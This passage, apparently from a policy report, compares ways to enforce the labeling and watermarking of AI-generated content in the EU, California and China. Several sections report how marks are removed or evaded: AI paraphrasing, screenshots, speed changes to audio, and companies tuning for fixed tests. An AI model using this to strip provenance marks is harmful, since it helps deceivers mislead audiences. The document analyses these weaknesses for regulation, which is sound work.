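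Testing multiplies the chance of punishment by ten, but the platform still does better by ignoring the rule if officials waive 19 fines out of 20. Complying is better for it only if it expects officials to impose more than about 13% of the fines due (€2 million ÷ €15 million). Making officials explain each waiver in public should help, because a lenient agency could no longer blame the lack of fines on the difficulty of detection.

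The scheme covers only files that arrive with their marks, so a platform could get a perfect score and still miss every fake whose maker removed the marks by taking a screenshot. The scheme also needs a legal duty that it can enforce. The EU imposes no such duty directly on platforms, and California's duty sets no percentage.

### A duty to read and preserve marks

California will soon require large platforms to read and preserve standard marks, and the proposed federal AI Labeling Act would require much the same. The European Commission's Code only encourages platforms to preserve metadata.

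The technical case for this duty is good, since Instagram labeled every C2PA file in the September test. California's privacy signal is a less encouraging precedent, since only about half of the websites measured recorded it. However, a few large platforms are easier to watch than thousands of websites.

The duty puts little burden on creators. A platform that reads marks instead of guessing will rarely accuse someone who used no AI. Platforms could evade the duty mainly by hiding the label in a description or treating an inconvenient mark as nonstandard. To prevent this, lawmakers could specify where the label goes and keep an official list of marks that every platform must read.

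Marks also disappear before a file reaches any platform. Signatories of the EU's Code promise to make their best efforts to keep existing metadata when a user feeds a marked file into their generator, and they promise not to offer or promote tools for removing marks. These promises don't cover editing apps whose makers haven't signed.

Preserving the original mark in text may be impossible. In *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday describe an experiment in which a second AI model paraphrased watermarked passages. Detection of the original watermark fell from 82% to between 5% and 7%. When the second model added its own watermark, a detector found the new one in roughly 40% of passages. A text's origin therefore stays traceable only if every AI tool that rewrites it adds a new mark.

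### Numerical standards and outside audits

Laws in the EU and California require marks that are "robust" or "extraordinarily difficult to remove" without specifying how robust or how difficult. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday propose that after ordinary editing, a detector should still recognize at least 90% of marked files and wrongly flag no more than 1% of unmarked ones. For the most sensitive uses, they propose 95% and 0.1%.

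The standard was tested on four published watermarks, using 500 marked and 500 unmarked outputs for each. Each detector was set to flag about 1% of unmarked outputs, and then the files were edited.

| Watermark | Edit | Detected before | Detected after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text (Google) | Paraphrase | 87% | 6% |
| SynthID-Text (Google) | Summary | 87% | 33% |
| AudioSeal (Meta, sound) | Changed speed | 100% | 3% |
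| AudioSeal (Meta, sound) | Added noise | 100% | 93% |
| PixelSeal (Meta, images) | Compression or noise | 100% | 100% |
| VideoSeal (Meta, video) | Changed speed | 100% | 100% |
| VideoSeal (Meta, video) | Added noise | 100% | 98% |

A 90% standard therefore looks realistic for images and video but not yet for text, and for sound it depends on the edit. The detector also flagged 28% of summaries of unmarked text, so the figure for summaries overstates the detector's performance. The tests used versions of the watermarks that anyone can run, and the companies' own products may perform differently. The tests also used ordinary edits, and someone determined to evade detection would try harder.

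The choice of test matters as much as the pass mark. Before any editing, SynthID-Text scored 87% here on passages of up to 200 tokens, but 39% at 200 tokens in the later study by Nemecek and colleagues, which used the same Google model and false positive rate. The prompts differed, and the settings may have too. A company free to choose the test could report the higher figure, so a numerical standard needs a fixed protocol. The EU's Code doesn't have one yet. Until recognized benchmarks exist, it accepts documented internal testing, subject to official review.

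Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, explain why editing harms text watermarks so quickly. In the kind of watermark they study, the detector checks each token against a pattern that depends on the four tokens before it, so replacing one token can spoil five clues. If an editor replaces a share δ of the tokens at random, the share of clues that survive is

(1 − δ)⁵

Replacing 10% of the tokens leaves about 59% of the clues intact. The detector can't separate these from the rest, so it needs about 2.9 times as much text (1 ÷ 0.59²) to reach the same certainty.

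Under one proposal, detectors would report one of three results: the evidence supports a watermark, does not support one, or is inconclusive. Regulators would set separate limits for wrongly finding a watermark and for wrongly ruling one out. In a simulation with those limits at 1% and 10%, and with 10% of tokens replaced, the detector confirmed the watermark in only 24% of marked 200-token texts and reported about two thirds as inconclusive. At 3,200 tokens, it confirmed 90%. Reporting doubtful texts as inconclusive protects innocent writers.

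The protection depends on calibrating the detector with similarly edited text. When Delbianco and colleagues calibrated it on clean text and then tested it on texts with 15% of the tokens replaced, it wrongly ruled out a watermark in at least 80% of the marked texts. They simulated only random replacement, which is much simpler than real paraphrasing.

Auditors would have to check some things that no outside test can reveal. For example, a company could give each customer a different secret watermark key, then identify who generated a text by checking which key matches it. Anthropic says its watermark can't be traced to a person, but Nemecek and colleagues point out that only an audit of the keys could confirm this. Nemecek and colleagues also want companies to disclose their watermark settings, and regulators to require results broken down by language and type of content.

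Companies may prepare for a fixed test, as Volkswagen did, so auditors would need to vary their tests and repeat them after launch. A company could also get a strong watermark certified and then run a weaker one. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday suggest publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the certified settings. An auditor could later compare the settings in use with this fingerprint without making the settings public.

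Their payment plan is weaker. Every provider would submit its watermark to a publicly funded test library, but a company using a system in a sensitive area, such as elections, would pay for the accredited audit. They model this on the way American laboratories test cryptographic software. The Gujarat experiment suggests that assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund would be safer.

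Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday think standards bodies could agree on provisional benchmarks within a year, but expect enforcement in high-risk areas to take two to four years. The EU's Code also gives providers a reason to delay improving their text detectors. It lets them restrict public access to detectors that are unreliable, so, as Delbianco and colleagues note, a provider that improves its detector may lose the right to restrict it.

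### Proof of marking before an app goes on sale

According to OCPL, China's app store checks in theory ensure that everything made with a downloaded app is already labeled when it reaches platforms. The checks target the small apps that did worst in the 2025 audit of image generators, and a developer shut out of the main stores loses far more than it would from a small fine.

An app store reviews what the developer submits, which may not match what the app produces. A reviewer could instead spend about an hour generating a dozen files and reading their metadata. Developers could still switch the marks off after approval, often from their own servers without updating the app. Services that run in a web browser never pass through a store.

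No study has compared how often apps mark AI content before and after an app store starts checking for it. The removal of apps in China shows that stores can act on an order, but not that their routine reviews work. Stores may also have conflicts of interest. Google, for example, runs a major app store and sells its own AI generator, so it would be reviewing its competitors' apps.

Governments could apply a similar condition to their own purchases. American agencies already do this for cryptographic software, which private laboratories test and the standards agency NIST then validates. A purchasing rule would affect business software more than the free apps people use to make memes.

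### Penalties that grow

The worked scheme doubles its fines because the research on American air pollution rules and the laboratory games both suggest that escalating penalties deter repeat offenders. *Watermarking Without Standards* proposes going beyond fines to public blacklists and the loss of licenses in regulated sectors.

Fines could also rise with the number of unmarked images a provider releases. Suppose a generator makes 10 million images a month and a test of 385 of them finds 30% unmarked. The provider has released about 3 million unmarked images, give or take half a million. At €0.10 each, it owes about €300,000 for the month. A provider with a hundredth of that output and the same failure rate owes €3,000. Because marking more images always lowers the fine, a provider that already breaks the rule still has a reason to improve, which it lacks under California's flat fine of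 $5,000 a day.

To set output-based fines, the regulator has to know a provider's total output, but the provider holds those figures and could understate them. Inspectors would need to compare its logs with its cloud computing bills or subscription numbers. Nobody seems to have tested output-based fines for labeling. Both kinds of penalty burden innocent creators only if regulators apply them to individuals based on classifier results.

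### Asking users to declare

A checkbox at upload for declaring AI content costs a platform almost nothing. Judging by earlier disclosure rules, it works best for people who post under a known identity and have an audience to lose, and it adds little against disposable accounts. Creators who declare their AI use may also lose views to rivals who hide theirs.

Users could declare AI content when they create it. The EU's Code encourages providers to build in a button that adds a visible label at that point. Someone who plans to deceive won't press it, but an advertising agency might find it easier than adding a notice later.

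### Codes that promise lighter treatment

A voluntary code can offer companies a presumption of compliance, meaning officials treat a firm that follows it as obeying the law unless they can prove otherwise. In Verfassungsblog, Friedl expected the EU's Code to create this presumption once the Commission approved it, but Delbianco and colleagues, writing after the approval, say it does not. They seem to be right, because under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

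According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), signatories can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, while other firms may have to compare their own measures with it point by point. A signatory can't choose among the commitments within a section. It can withdraw at any time with a letter from a senior executive, but it then loses the benefits of signing.

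The Code saves regulators from judging a different technical solution for every company. It also turned a vague duty into specific commitments within months, faster than formal standards could have. But nobody has yet compared signatories' marking before and after they signed. If officials check mainly paperwork, a company could sign, test its own marking leniently and attract less scrutiny than a rival whose marking works better. This risk is greater under the proposed federal bill, because following an approved standard would count as compliance.

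### A standing forum

Friedl thinks no single technical fix will last. He wants a permanent forum, led by the regulator, in which AI providers, platforms, researchers and civil society groups would have to take part. As the problems change, they would regularly revisit questions such as who may use which detector.

A forum of this kind could have dealt with the mismatched metadata formats that made platforms miss marks in March 2026, a problem that called for an agreement between engineers more than for a fine. The European Commission planned a weaker version for September 2026, with two task forces in which signatories could share practices and comment on how the Code was working. The Code encourages signatories to take part but does not require it.

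Friedl offers no example of such a forum improving compliance. Large companies could send enough experts to dominate it, or cite unfinished discussions as a reason to delay. A regulator that wanted to avoid confrontation could also hold meetings instead of bringing cases. Publishing the minutes and setting deadlines would help, but someone outside the forum would still need to test whether members did what they had agreed to do.

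### Should the rules pursue deception instead?

Friedl objects more fundamentally to the EU's aim of making all AI content detectable. Providers have to mark both a cartoon and a cloned voice used in bank fraud, though the risks are very different. He would prefer that lawmakers decide which content is deceptive and design a response to each kind. The people who do the most harm are also the most likely to remove a mark or use a generator that never adds one.

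Narrower rules would leave regulators with fewer posts to consider. Of the 500 posts Rijsbosch and colleagues examined, 177 were generated or manipulated, but only 75 met the EU's definition of a deepfake. A law against fraud or impersonation can also be enforced without proof that AI was involved, which avoids the hardest part of detection.

Someone still has to decide which content is deceptive. Trained researchers using a detailed codebook agreed only moderately on some parts of the deepfake definition before they discussed their differences. They also found potentially harmful content that the definition didn't cover, such as obviously stylized pictures of politicians. Officials who judge deception case by case could be lenient with a favored company or target a satirist. American courts have already struck down several laws against political deepfakes.

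The objection is much stronger against visible labels on everything than against hidden marks. An AI provider can't know whether a generated clip of a flooded street will end up in a film or in a false news report, so it has to add the mark before anyone can judge the use. Lawmakers can require hidden marks on all output and reserve visible labels and most enforcement for content likely to mislead. The EU and China already divide their labeling duties roughly this way.

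### The designs side by side

The ratings below are judgments. "Resistance to forbearance" means how hard it would be for officials to go easy on violators without the public noticing.

| Design | Cost of detection | Resistance to forbearance | Burden on innocent creators | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced tests with published scores | Low | Medium; high if fines follow automatically | Low | Strong that tests find failures; moderate that publicity changes behavior |
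| Platform duty to read and preserve marks | Low for marked files | Medium, since outsiders can run the same test | Very low | Moderate; the technology works, but a similar privacy duty had mixed results |
| Numerical standards with independent audits | High at first, lower once benchmarks exist | Medium to high if results are public | Low if detectors can report "inconclusive" | Moderate for independent audits; weak for text watermarks |
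| App store access conditional on marking | Low for the regulator; stores do the work | Medium | Low, though small developers face extra work | Weak |
| Penalties that escalate or rise with output | Depends on the tests behind them | Medium; high if the schedule is automatic | Low when aimed at companies | Moderate for escalation; none for output-based fines |
| Self-declaration by users | Low to ask, high to verify | Low | Medium, since honest users may lose views | Moderate for identifiable professionals; weak for anonymous accounts |
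| Voluntary codes with lighter supervision | Low | Low unless officials test signatories | Very low | Weak |
| Standing forum led by the regulator | Low | Low | Low | None yet |
| Rules aimed only at deceptive content | High, because officials judge each case | Low | Low for most AI artists, higher for satirists | Weak |
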